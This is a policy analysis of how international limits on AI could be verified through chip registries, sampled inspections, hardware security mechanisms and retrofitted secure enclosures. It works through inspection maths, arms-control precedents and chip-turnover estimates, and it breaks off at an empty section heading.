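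The number of governments involved also matters. Scher and Thiergart suggest that concentrating AI chips in fewer countries, such as through export controls, would reduce the number whose participation is crucial. An agreement between two or three chip-rich states would then be less like the container programme, which involved hundreds of ports. They also point out that effective verification methods can help bring about an agreement, citing a study of the treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. If so, political will results partly from R&D, and governments needn't wait for it before funding research.

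### Where the United States and China stand in late 2026

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China, the two countries that matter most for AI chips, agreed to hold regular discussions on AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets out both governments' wording. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while the Chinese version says "AI Dialogue". Both governments say the purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits. Neither announcement of the talks mentions limits on AI or ways of checking them.

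*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes a summit without major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the new working groups could stop problems from escalating. The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. They extended their trade truce by only two months, whereas most verification hardware would need years.

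Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 11 November that the two countries had launched the dialogue. Later that month Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither side has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). At the same time, Washington was tightening a ban on Chinese companies. A promise about who makes military decisions would also be very hard to check, because it concerns procedures inside each country's armed forces rather than the number or use of chips.

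Trump and Xi don't seem to share the level of alarm assumed in the ratings. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi spoke of the need to develop it under human control. Congress created an agency and gave it legal deadlines within ten weeks of the September 11 attacks, whereas in the ten weeks after the Washington summit, the US and China started a dialogue and agreed on a principle for military AI.

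These steps mainly affect the consent of rivals, one of the five parts of political will, and only at the earliest stage. A channel for reporting incidents could build some trust, and officials who already know each other could negotiate faster after a serious accident. But neither government has agreed through these talks to let the other inspect a data centre. Legal authority can advance separately, through legislation such as the Chip Security Act, which deals with the location of exported American chips and doesn't depend on Beijing's consent.

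The development times in the 2024 ratings start when governments make verification a priority, and nothing announced in these talks suggests that either government has done so yet.

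## Inspections, registries and cameras: the mechanisms rated at under one or two years

A verification regime that began in the next few months would have to work with existing chips, even if their security is poor. Scher and Thiergart outline a regime for locating chips that needs no new hardware. Owners declare their chips, inspectors check a sample, cameras and guarded exits make it hard to remove the rest, and officials track new chips from the factory. Scher and Thiergart rate registries, chip counts and factory inspections at under a year, and monitored perimeters at under two years.

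### How the regime would work

The regime starts with each government declaring the data centres on its territory that hold AI chips, and each owner registering its chips and their locations. When a chip is sold, its new owner and location are added to the register. Scher and Thiergart would also register data centres that have no AI chips yet but could house them later. They suggest a cut-off of one megawatt, enough to power about 1,000 H100s. This cut-off would bring in thousands or tens of thousands of sites.

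Inspectors then compare the register with the chips in the racks. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes such a visit for American export controls. The owner first sends an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, shipping records and the names of the staff who will receive the inspectors. At the site, the inspectors count the chips, read the serial numbers of a random sample and photograph what they find.

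Inspectors should also check that the machines work and that the staff are who they claim to be. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme involved filling a site with non-working replica servers that carried the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

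A stronger test is to make a running chip prove its identity with a secret key. Scher and Thiergart estimate that secure chip identities would take one to three years to develop. A chip count ready within a year would therefore rely mainly on serial numbers, which they say a determined adversary can defeat, and on inspectors who look inside the machines.

Owners could also move chips between visits. To prevent this, inspectors would install their own cameras facing the chips, and both sides would watch the exits through which equipment passes. Avellar and Grunewald recommend placing each camera in view of another, so that anyone who tampers with one appears on the other's footage. If the inspectors watch from abroad, an operator might replace the live video with AI-generated video. The inspectors can make this harder by asking staff to do something unscripted, such as holding up a code.

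New chips are easier to track because so few plants make them. *How to Catch a GPU* proposes following each chip through fabrication, testing, packaging and installation, and halting production at any plant where this is impossible. A chain of custody, a record of who is responsible for a chip at each stage, gives companies a reason to cooperate. Under the scheme in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the latest recorded holder is responsible if a chip goes missing, so every seller has to care who it sells to.

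### How many chips inspectors need to check

Inspectors can learn a lot from a small sample. Suppose a share f of the chips on the register is missing. A chip picked at random is in its place with probability 1 − f, so the probability that n random checks all miss the gap is:

(1 − f)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, this has to be 0.05 or less, which gives:

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − f)

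If 1% of the chips are missing, n is 2.996 ÷ 0.01005, or 299 checks after rounding up. A good approximation for 95% confidence is 3 ÷ f.

As long as the register is much larger than the sample, its size barely affects the number of checks needed, but it does determine how many chips a given percentage represents. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide, which the table rounds to 20 million.

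| Share missing | Chips missing out of 20 million | Checks for 95% confidence | Checks for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,000,000 | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 200,000 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

A 1% gap in a worldwide register would be large enough for several forbidden training runs. Finding a gap of 10,000 chips would take about 6,000 checks. ChinaTalk's *How to Enforce the Chip Ban* similarly estimates that with 5,000 inspections a year, the American export-control agency could be more than 90% confident that nobody was smuggling enough chips for a supercomputer. By the formula above, 5,000 checks give a 90% chance of finding a gap of about 9,200 chips in 20 million.

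The formula assumes that inspectors always recognise a missing chip. If replicas fooled them half the time, inspectors would need 598 checks to detect that 1% of chips were missing. The formula also assumes that inspectors choose from the whole register and that the chips stay in place. Cameras matter because an owner with two half-empty data centres could otherwise move the same chips from one to the other ahead of the inspectors.

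Honest owners can also fail the test, because faulty chips get replaced. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of the chips each year because of faults. If owners updated the register only once a year, up to 0.45% of its entries could be out of date by the end of the year. A sample of 299 would then have a 74% chance of including at least one wrong entry. Owners therefore need to log replacements promptly, and inspectors need a way to tell a broken chip from a diverted one.

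The cost of inspections looks manageable. Grunewald estimates in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* that about 70 site inspections a month per million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of any given chip within six months, assuming auditors visit the largest sites most often. These inspections would cost about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or 0.005% of the chips' purchase price.

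That works out at about $3,000 per inspection, which may be realistic for a commercial auditor but seems low for a team sent by a rival government. Even at 100 times the price, the inspections would cost 0.5% of the chips' value each year. Finding enough inspectors may be harder than paying for them. At Grunewald's inspection rate, 20.2 million chips would need about 17,000 inspections a year, whereas the US Bureau of Industry and Security makes about 1,500 end-use checks a year for all the goods it controls.

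### Chips that nobody declared

Sampling tests whether the chips on a list are where they should be. It can't find chips that were never listed, so it matters who writes the list.

The case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, shows why it matters who writes the list an inspector works from. According to press reports cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found servers equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved where the rest went. If an inspector had worked from the import records, about 37% of the listed GPUs would have been missing, and checking seven at random would have had a 95% chance of revealing at least one missing GPU. If Megaspeed had written the list itself and declared only the 86,000, checking the listed GPUs would not have revealed the missing ones, however many were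 checked.

Registries should therefore start from manufacturers' sales records wherever possible. Scher and Thiergart note that millions of AI chips already exist and that, as far as they know, nobody has tracked them centrally. Their report lists tracking existing chips among the tasks that governments must start well in advance, which is hard to reconcile with a rating of under a year for the registry. The two are compatible only if the rating refers to a working registry of the chips that owners declare, rather than a complete one.

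A register like that could cover most chips quickly. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. A separate survey of large data centres, based on public sources, located only about 15% of the chips, but the big owners could supply the missing addresses.

The remaining 4.5 million chips would take longer. About 1.1 million are attributed to China as a whole, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. *How to Catch a GPU* expects investigators to trace many of these too, but to leave around a million unaccounted for. Baker and colleagues also say that existing chips would be a challenge, though verifiers could perhaps confirm the locations and owners of many of them afterwards.

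Smuggled chips are the hardest to account for. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Selling these chips isn't illegal in China, so their owners might declare them if the Chinese government required it, but doing so could expose their suppliers.

Searches for hidden sites would help find only the larger ones. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that satellites can usually find a data centre with the power of 10,000 H100s, because its cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and at 100 the whole installation fits inside a 12-metre container. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape detection if a state actively conceals it.

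Nuclear inspectors made the mistake of concentrating on what states declared. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that the early system for checking civil nuclear material repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities. Governments greatly strengthened the system after Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections. The strongest versions have had no known major failures, but they supplement visits to declared sites with tips from intelligence agencies and the right to investigate suspicious places.

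### Can access replace technology?

Scher and Thiergart have in mind substitutions such as having an inspector count chips that have no trustworthy way to report their own location. This shortens the R&D time but creates a diplomatic problem, because a government has to let the inspector in.

For locating declared chips, the argument mostly holds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classes physical inspection as "currently deployable", although it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. States have accepted comparable intrusions. Baker notes that nearly all states disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. He doubts that states would accept equally demanding checks on AI while they treat AI security as a fairly low priority.

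Access is a weaker substitute when inspectors need to know what the chips are doing. Someone standing next to a rack can see that it is running, but not what it is computing. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, think that inspections would probably detect forbidden training only if the chips also kept logs of their activity. Inspectors could read the developer's code instead, but the developer would lose some secrecy.

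Harack and colleagues see this conflict between openness and security as the central political difficulty for some AI agreements. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computations today. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about the near term, largely because they allow for governments giving up some secrecy, whereas Harack and colleagues want methods that protect even very sensitive military uses. The disagreement depends mainly on how much exposure a frightened government would tolerate, which engineers can't estimate.

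A less intrusive option, suggested by Avellar and Grunewald, is to ask owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. Inspectors never enter the data centre, and a chip that has left the country is unlikely to arrive in time. This suits export controls, where the main worry is that chips have crossed a border. It would be much less useful for a treaty between rivals, because a chip from a secret site in the same country could arrive as quickly as one from the declared site.

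### How long earlier inspectorates took to start

Past arms-control treaties provide a comparison for these ratings. The table covers four of them. The INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles and START I on long-range nuclear weapons were agreements between Washington and Moscow. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the Chemical Weapons Convention have many members. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out inspections under the NPT, and a new organisation in The Hague does so under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

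| Treaty | Signed | In force | First inspections | Time from signature | Wider operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | December 1987 | June 1988 | July 1988 | 7 months | Initial inspections complete by the end of August 1988 |
| START I | July 1991 | December 1994 | March 1995 | 3 years 7 months | Initial inspections complete by mid-1995 |
| NPT | July 1968 | March 1970 | Not before February 1972, when the first safeguards agreement under the treaty took effect | At least 3 years 7 months | Agreement covering West Germany, Italy and five other European states in force from February 1977 |
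| Chemical Weapons Convention | January 1993 | April 1997 | June 1997 | Over 4 years | Inspections of American commercial plants from 2000 |

Only the INF Treaty produced inspections within a year of signature. Most of the delay for START and the Chemical Weapons Convention came before the treaties took effect. The Soviet Union broke up five months after signing START, and four successor states then had to take on its obligations. The Chemical Weapons Convention could not enter into force until 180 days after the 65th country ratified it.

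Inspections began within about three months of those two treaties and the INF Treaty entering into force, but staff had been preparing before that. The United States set up its On-Site Inspection Agency in January 1988, so even the fastest case took around half a year of preparation. Scher and Thiergart's "under a year" is plausible for first inspections if governments ratify as quickly as they did in 1988, which their assumption of strong political will roughly implies. A planner who counts from signing, however, should allow for several years.

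The NPT was slow for a different reason. The IAEA already had a safeguards system, but the treaty left each country to negotiate its own inspection agreement and allowed roughly two years for this after it took effect. The European agreement in the table took almost seven years. The INF Treaty avoided this delay by including detailed inspection procedures from the start, and an AI agreement could do the same.

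The INF Treaty is also a test of the rating for monitored perimeters. It let each side station up to 30 inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants. American inspectors reached the Soviet plant at Votkinsk in July 1988, but the X-ray scanner for looking inside missile canisters did not enter service until early 1990, a little under two years after the treaty took effect. This is in line with Scher and Thiergart's estimate.

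The comparison does not hold for the number of sites. If each of 100 AI data centres needed a team of 30, the regime would need 3,000 resident inspectors. Cameras could reduce that number, and so could moving chips into fewer buildings, which Scher and Thiergart recommend starting early. No arms-control precedent in the table shows that governments could equip 100 such gates in two years.

Private ownership could cause further delay. Most American AI chips belong to companies, as do the commercial chemical plants covered by the Chemical Weapons Convention. Congress passed the law implementing the convention only in 1998, and international inspectors first visited those plants about three years after the treaty took effect. Governments could avoid a similar delay by passing inspection laws before or during negotiations.

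They could also start with a smaller domestic scheme. Grunewald estimates, with high uncertainty, that three full-time officials could set up an export-audit programme in two to five months. Baker recommends building a limited system early, with legal powers that allow it to expand, and notes that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones.

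## Building mechanisms into new chips: development time and chip turnover

Inspectors could start counting chips within months, but they can't see what a chip is computing, and they must return repeatedly. A hardware-enabled mechanism, which is a security or reporting function in the chip or attached to it, could take over part of their work. It might record what the chip has run or stop the chip when a licence expires. If engineers build the function into a new chip design, chips already in use will lack it. The total wait is then the development time plus chip turnover, the time it takes for the new chips to provide most of the computing power in use.

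### From specification to installed chips

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into each AI chip. Each block would control a simple but essential operation, such as routing data, and would stop it once the block had used up an allowance that falls as the chip works. To renew the allowance, the block would generate a random number, which the chip's owner would send to an authoriser such as a regulator. The authoriser would return a digitally signed licence that works only for that number. To run the chip without a licence, someone would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits next to them.

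The work begins with a specification of what the feature must do and which attackers it must withstand. Some political decisions are also necessary at this stage. The blocks check signatures with the authoriser's public key, which Petrie would fix permanently in the circuits. Governments would therefore have to decide who holds the matching private key before production starts, although they could agree on the rules for granting licences later.

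Engineers then design the circuits and fit them into the chip. Petrie describes adding the blocks as standard procedure, because chip companies already use many ready-made circuits from other firms, and 10,000 blocks would take up only about 0.5% of an H100. The blocks could still complicate the chip's layout, and a faulty one could stop a legitimate owner's chip from working. An outside team can design a block, but the company that designs the chip has to add it to the chip.

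Testing starts on computer models of the design and continues on "first silicon", the first real chips from the factory. A batch of advanced chips typically takes several months to make, so a serious flaw that engineers find only at this point can delay the chip by months. A treaty also needs tests by people who don't trust the manufacturer. Petrie suggests that they audit the final design, then take apart and image a sample of finished chips to look for unauthorised changes.

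Volume production can grow quickly once a chip design works. Based on sales estimates from the research group Epoch AI, Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, made up about 8% of the AI computing power Nvidia sold in the third quarter of 2022, 70% two quarters later and 98% by the end of 2023. The next generation, Blackwell, went from about a third of Nvidia's data-centre revenue to nearly 70% of its revenue from AI computing hardware in one quarter of 2025.

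Installation adds about three months, based on Epoch AI's rough guess at the time between a chip's sale and its first use in a data centre. A new gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, but construction can proceed while engineers are still designing the chips.

The product cycle can cause a longer delay than any of these steps. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia first shipped the A100 in June 2020, the H100 in about October 2022 and the B200 in late 2024. A feature that misses the deadline for one generation may have to wait about two years for the next. Sometimes an update between generations offers an earlier opportunity. The B300, an update of the B200, followed within about a year and included changes to the part of the chip that does the calculations.

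### Estimates of the development time

Aarne, Fist and Withers made an early estimate in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), written for the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS). They judge that leading firms could make AI chips secure enough with 18 months to four years of technical work.

The lower estimate is short because much of the technology already exists. iPhones refuse to install unauthorised apps, and Google can check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. AI chips already have some of the necessary parts, but they lack protection against a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip.

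CNAS distinguishes between minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, and suggests introducing the features in stages. Exported chips would first get a software-based licence. Tamper-evident chips would come next, for places inspectors can occasionally visit, and later generations would move towards tamper-proofing, which would reduce the need for visits. The lower end of the range therefore seems more plausible for chips that inspectors can examine, and the upper end for chips that must resist tampering without relying on inspection.

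The estimate covers only the time firms need once they have decided to do the work, and a chip company has little commercial reason to make its products easier for governments to restrict. CNAS proposes that the US government offer companies better access to export markets in return. It is also unclear whether the 18 months include manufacturing. If they don't, manufacturing adds several months before chips are ready to ship.

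Some later accounts quote this estimate with another four years for the chips to spread. CNAS's own summary doesn't give that figure, only that developing and deploying the mechanisms would most likely take years, or months in the most optimistic case.

Scher and Thiergart think that developing chips with better security would take at least two years. They add more than a year for those chips to spread, citing a 2024 post on hardware-enabled mechanisms by Lennart Heim, a researcher on compute governance. "More than a year" sets no upper limit, but simple arithmetic can narrow the range.

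### The turnover formula

Suppose the installed base, all the AI chips in use, has a total computing power of K today and grows by a factor of G every year. After t years the total is K × Gᵗ. Suppose also that every chip added from today has the new feature. The only chips without it are then the ones already in use today, and their computing power can't be more than K. Their share of the total is at most K ÷ (K × Gᵗ), which is G⁻ᵗ. The share with the feature is therefore at least:

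1 − G⁻ᵗ

If the installed base of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, new chips make up at least 60% of it after one year, 84% after two and 94% after three. If it grows 1.3-fold a year, the figures are 23%, 41% and 54%. These shares are exact if no old chips go out of use, and higher if some do.

Turning the formula round gives the time needed to reach a chosen share s:

t = ln(1 ÷ (1 − s)) ÷ ln G

At 2.5-fold annual growth, the new chips supply half of the computing power after nine months, 90% after two and a half years and 99% only after five years. At 1.3-fold annual growth, they take 2.6 years to reach half and almost nine years to reach 90%.

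The Hopper generation is a rough test of the formula. Epoch AI estimates that the installed computing power of Nvidia's chips grew about fourfold between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2024, while Hopper's share of it rose from 3% to 77%. The formula would give a final share of at least 75% if all the added chips had been Hoppers and no other chips had been retired.

### How fast the installed base is growing

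The result depends heavily on G, the growth rate of the installed base, but some published rates measure growth in sales instead. For example, Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023.

If sales grow steadily for long enough, the total number of units sold grows at the same rate as annual sales. For example, if sales have always grown 2.5-fold a year and were 100 units last year, they were 40 the year before, 16 the year before that, and so on, for a total of about 167 units. This year's 250 units bring the total to about 417, which is 2.5 times 167.

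Real sales have been less steady. They surged in 2023 and were large compared with the number of chips already in use, so for a while the installed base grew faster than sales. Epoch AI estimates that the installed base tripled in 2025. By November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported growth of 2.6-fold in a year. A value of 2.5 for G is therefore realistic for now and perhaps slightly cautious. An older estimate of 2.3 covers only Nvidia and ends in 2024, while another of 3.3 covers all major designers but includes the surge.

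Growth may not stay this high. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, though they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Supply is also tight, and CNAS (2026) reports that AI company leaders consistently name AI chip manufacturing capacity as the bottleneck.

For the installed base to grow only 1.3-fold, sales would have to change much more sharply. In the example above, the base was 167 units and last year's sales were 100, so this year's sales would have to fall by half, to 50. A financial crash or a treaty might cause that.

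### Slow starts, missing manufacturers and old chips

The table shows the share of computing power that has the feature under less favourable assumptions. The first five rows leave out chip retirement. In the last two rows, factories make only enough chips to replace those that retire, and every chip lasts exactly five years.

| Assumption | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
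| Installed base grows 2.5-fold a year | 60% | 84% | 94% |
| The same, but half of the first year's new computing power lacks the feature | 30% | 72% | 89% |
| The same as the first row, but 40% of new computing power always lacks it | 36% | 50% | 56% |
| Annual sales stay at the previous year's level | 38% | 55% | 64% |
| Installed base grows 1.3-fold a year | 23% | 41% | 54% |
| No growth, with chips of all ages in equal numbers | 20% | 40% | 60% |
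| No growth, with mostly young chips | 2% | 5% | 15% |

A gradual start to production, as in the second row, makes a large difference at first. If the base grows from 1 to 2.5 in the first year and half of the added 1.5 lacks the feature, then 1.75 of the 2.5 lacks it and only 30% has it. Any later target is then reached about seven months later than if all new chips had the feature from the start. Hopper did slightly better than the assumed half, making up about 63% of the computing power that Nvidia sold in the generation's first four quarters.

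Manufacturers that don't adopt the feature are a more lasting problem. Epoch AI attributes over 60% of the world's AI computing power to Nvidia, so if Nvidia alone adopted the feature and kept that share, coverage would level off at around 60%. Other designers are becoming more important. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the previous quarter.

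CNAS notes that only a few allied countries would have to coordinate, because they contain the supply chain for the most advanced chips. That is enough for export controls, but a treaty with China would also have to cover the chips that China makes for itself. According to Epoch AI, about 10% of the AI computing power added since 2022, counting Chinese-made chips, has ended up in China.

How long chips last is uncertain. Epoch AI's model uses an average of five years, which lies between the average times to failure in two records. In one, 18,688 Nvidia GPUs ran for six years, and each failed about once every 2.9 years. In the other, 16,384 H100s training Meta's Llama 3.1 had 268 GPU failures in 54 days, or about one failure per chip every nine years. Some of these failures will have been repairable, so the chips may last longer.

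Owners also retire working chips once newer ones are much cheaper to run. Epoch AI found that, for the more recent designs, a median of 3.9 years passed between a chip's release and its last known use in training one of the ten largest models of the day. Chips can do other work after that, so their working lives can be longer. Scarcity also gives owners a reason to keep older chips. CNAS noted in May 2026 that renting an H100 cost more than it had several years earlier, although much better chips had since come out.

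Retiring old chips has little effect while the fleet is growing fast. With 2.5-fold annual growth and a five-year life, only about 15% of today's chips would be gone after three years, which raises the share in the first row from 94% to 95%. When growth stops, new chips only replace retired ones. In a fleet that has been growing 2.5-fold a year, replacement would be slow at first because about 60% of the computing power is less than a year old. The share with the feature would be only 39% after four years, and most of the replacement would happen in the fifth year. By comparison, a fleet with equal numbers of every age would replace a fifth of its chips each year.

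### Development and turnover together

At the present rate of growth, developing the mechanisms and getting them into half of the world's computing power would take between two and a half and five years. This includes CNAS's 18 months to four years of development, three months for installation and nine months of turnover. Scher and Thiergart's range for secure new chips, which also includes turnover, is very similar at two to five years, so it makes sense if covering half of computing power is enough. Reaching 94% would take about two and a quarter years more, for a total of roughly five to seven years. A gradual start to production would add seven months to either total.

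Epoch AI also observes that older generations of Nvidia chips tend to supply less than half of the total computing power around four years after their introduction. This figure is not directly comparable with the formula's nine months, because the two start from different dates. Epoch AI counts from the launch of the older generation, which is still the newest on sale for roughly the first two years. The formula starts once the next generation has taken over sales.

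Nvidia began shipping the A100 in June 2020, and its generation's share of computing power fell below half in early 2024, a little under four years later. Hopper, which replaced it, was shipping by October 2022 and passed half in the second quarter of 2024, about a year and a half later. That is still twice as long as nine months, partly because sales took time to build up and partly because Nvidia's installed base grew only about 1.7-fold in 2023. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* gives a looser limit of three years for new flagship chips to supply most of the computing power.

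Adding four years to the development time is therefore too pessimistic if the aim is for chips with the mechanism to make up half of the installed base, because that would take four years only if the base grew about 1.2-fold a year. Four years is about right if the aim is near-complete coverage, since after four years of 2.5-fold annual growth these chips would make up 97% of the base.

### When an agreement slows chip production

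All the fast results depend on factories producing very large numbers of new chips, which an agreement to limit AI might well restrict. Suppose a treaty froze the world's total computing power on the day secure chips went on sale, and allowed new chips only as replacements. Two years later, about 5% of computing power would be on secure chips. If secure chips had instead gone on sale two years before the freeze, the share would already be 84% when the freeze began. If all chip production stopped before the first secure chip was made, the share would stay at zero.

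The order of events can therefore matter more than shortening development by a year, which is a reason to put security features into chips before anyone has agreed to use them. CNAS notes that governments need not activate the features immediately, and that having them in place would allow a quick response to new dangers. With a design like Petrie's, in which chips always need a licence, the authoriser could grant licences to every owner automatically until an agreement took effect. Companies would still have to accept chips that someone else might one day disable.

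A treaty could also keep the factories running and require owners to hand in an old chip for each secure one they receive. If total computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, a year's production adds 1.5 times the starting amount, so less than a year's output could in principle replace all the existing computing power. This would be expensive, since 100,000 H100s would cost $2.6 billion before servers and buildings, at Epoch AI's estimated average 2025 price of about $25,600 each. The exchange would also be risky if governments couldn't find all the old chips, because an owner who hid some would have both old and secure chips.

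### Why a small share can still be a large amount

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. In practice, a large training run uses only part of that capacity, say 40%. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, would therefore perform:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 10²⁶ FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, the largest run it knew of in mid-2026, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The cluster could do that much computation in about five months. Clusters of this size are no longer unusual. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 1, a data centre in Tennessee, reached the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024.

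Suppose that 20 million chips, roughly the worldwide total used earlier to work out inspection samples, lack the feature and are each as powerful as an H100. If the world's computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, after three years these chips supply only about 6% of it, but all 20 million remain, enough for 200 clusters of 100,000.

To leave fewer than 100,000 of the original 20 million chips without the feature, coverage would have to reach 99.5%. After three years of growth in the total number of chips, it would have to reach 99.97%, because 100,000 would be a much smaller fraction of the total. New production raises coverage but doesn't reduce the number of old chips, which falls only through retirement, confiscation or modification. Epoch AI's model assumes that chip lifespans average five years, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. On that assumption, if all 20 million chips were new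 at the start, it would take almost nine years until fewer than 100,000 were left.

Whether the share of chips with the feature matters more than the number without it depends on the rule governments want to check. With no agreement in place, the compute used to train the leading language models has been growing about fivefold a year, so a fixed stock of old chips soon falls behind the frontier. Under a fixed limit on training, however, those chips would remain just as able to break the limit, and more efficient algorithms would let their owners do more with the same 10²⁶ FLOP each year. A government planning for a treaty should therefore set targets for both the share and the number.

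New secure chips would at least stop the inspectors' task from growing. In this example, the world's computing power rises almost 16-fold in three years, but the number of chips that need cameras and visits stays at 20 million or falls. Reducing that number faster would require dealing with the old chips directly, for instance by attaching secure processors to them.

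## Adding secure processors to existing chips: can a retrofit avoid the wait?

The most developed proposal for such a retrofit is the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG). It is based on a concept by David Dalrymple of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) set out an early design. ARIA then commissioned a longer three-part report, published in April 2025.

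### How the device works

A FlexHEG puts a small secure processor next to the AI chip and seals both in an enclosure. Data and instructions entering or leaving the chip pass through the secure processor, which can check, encrypt or block them. The chip's owner could then prove that a model took less than a certain amount of compute to train, without showing anyone the model. Software alone could do this with cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing else, but these remain "egregiously expensive" for AI, according to the Institute for Progress' *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*.

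The secure processor can be much slower than the AI chip because it only has to check samples of the chip's work. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests that it should be able to repeat the work of one of the 192 processing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip.

A rule could limit the number of operations that go into a model. Each secure processor keeps a log of how many operations each chip has contributed, and sends the log with any results. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and passes the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and passes it back. If the chips kept only running totals, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. With a separate entry for each chip, the log correctly adds up to 3,000. The processors can stop the run when the sum reaches the limit.

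An owner might try to evade the limit by saving a half-trained model and bringing it back later as if it were new data. To counter this, Petrie and Aarne propose delaying any data that the owner can't explain. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP and a delay of three months, a forbidden run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need ten stages, and the delays alone would take more than two years.

Governments can change the rules after installation. The processor accepts an update only if enough of the named parties have signed it, for example four governments out of five, so no government can impose or remove a rule alone. Owners could refuse to install an update, so the design can also require a new licence every few months. With a three-month licence, an owner can delay a new rule by three months at most.

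The enclosure stops the owner from bypassing the processor, and can be tamper-evident or tamper-proof. A tamper-proof one has sensors, such as a fine conductive mesh in its walls, and disables the chip if they detect a breach. One effective way to disable a chip is to blow thousands or millions of tiny fuses inside it, but engineers would have to design these into the chip from the start. For existing chips, Petrie and Aarne suggest capacitors that would destroy the chip with a surge of voltage.

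### Why the enclosure is the hardest part

Engineers could base the secure processor on an existing design. The enclosure is harder to design, because it has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip and accommodate fast data connections without leaving openings for tools. In April 2025 only four devices on sale had the top rating under FIPS 140, an American security standard. They protect small cryptographic processors, which produce much less heat than AI chips.

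It is also doubtful that any enclosure would stop a state. In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues considered it unclear whether states could break into the best ones. Eight months later, Petrie and Aarne thought they probably could, at an unknown cost per device. If that cost were $10,000, a state could break into the enclosures of 100,000 individually sealed chips for $1 billion, which is within the budget of the adversary that Scher and Thiergart assume. If each enclosure held eight chips, the total would fall to $125 million.

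A treaty that allows inspections can work with less protection. Tamper-evident enclosures may be enough, unless a single violation would do too much damage before anyone found it. Suppose the world's roughly 20 million AI chips sit in 2.5 million sealed servers of eight. To free 100,000 chips, a state would have to open 12,500 servers, or 0.5% of the total. If inspectors can always recognise tampering, the sampling formula used earlier for missing chips gives about 600 random checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one opened server.

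Larger enclosures are quicker to design, because engineers don't have to fit them closely around each chip, but they make repairs more awkward. At the failure rate in Meta's Llama 3.1 training run, about one failure per chip every nine years, a sealed rack of 72 chips would have about eight failures a year, and each repair would give someone a reason to open the enclosure. Operators could include spare chips and leave the broken ones inside, but some ways of networking chips make this difficult.

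Petrie and Aarne think the main uncertainty is how easily engineers could fit the device into modern servers at short notice. They also think automatically checking what a group of chips has computed needs significant research. But neither problem depends on an attacker's skill as the enclosure does, so further testing is more likely to settle them.

### What a retrofit saves and what it needs

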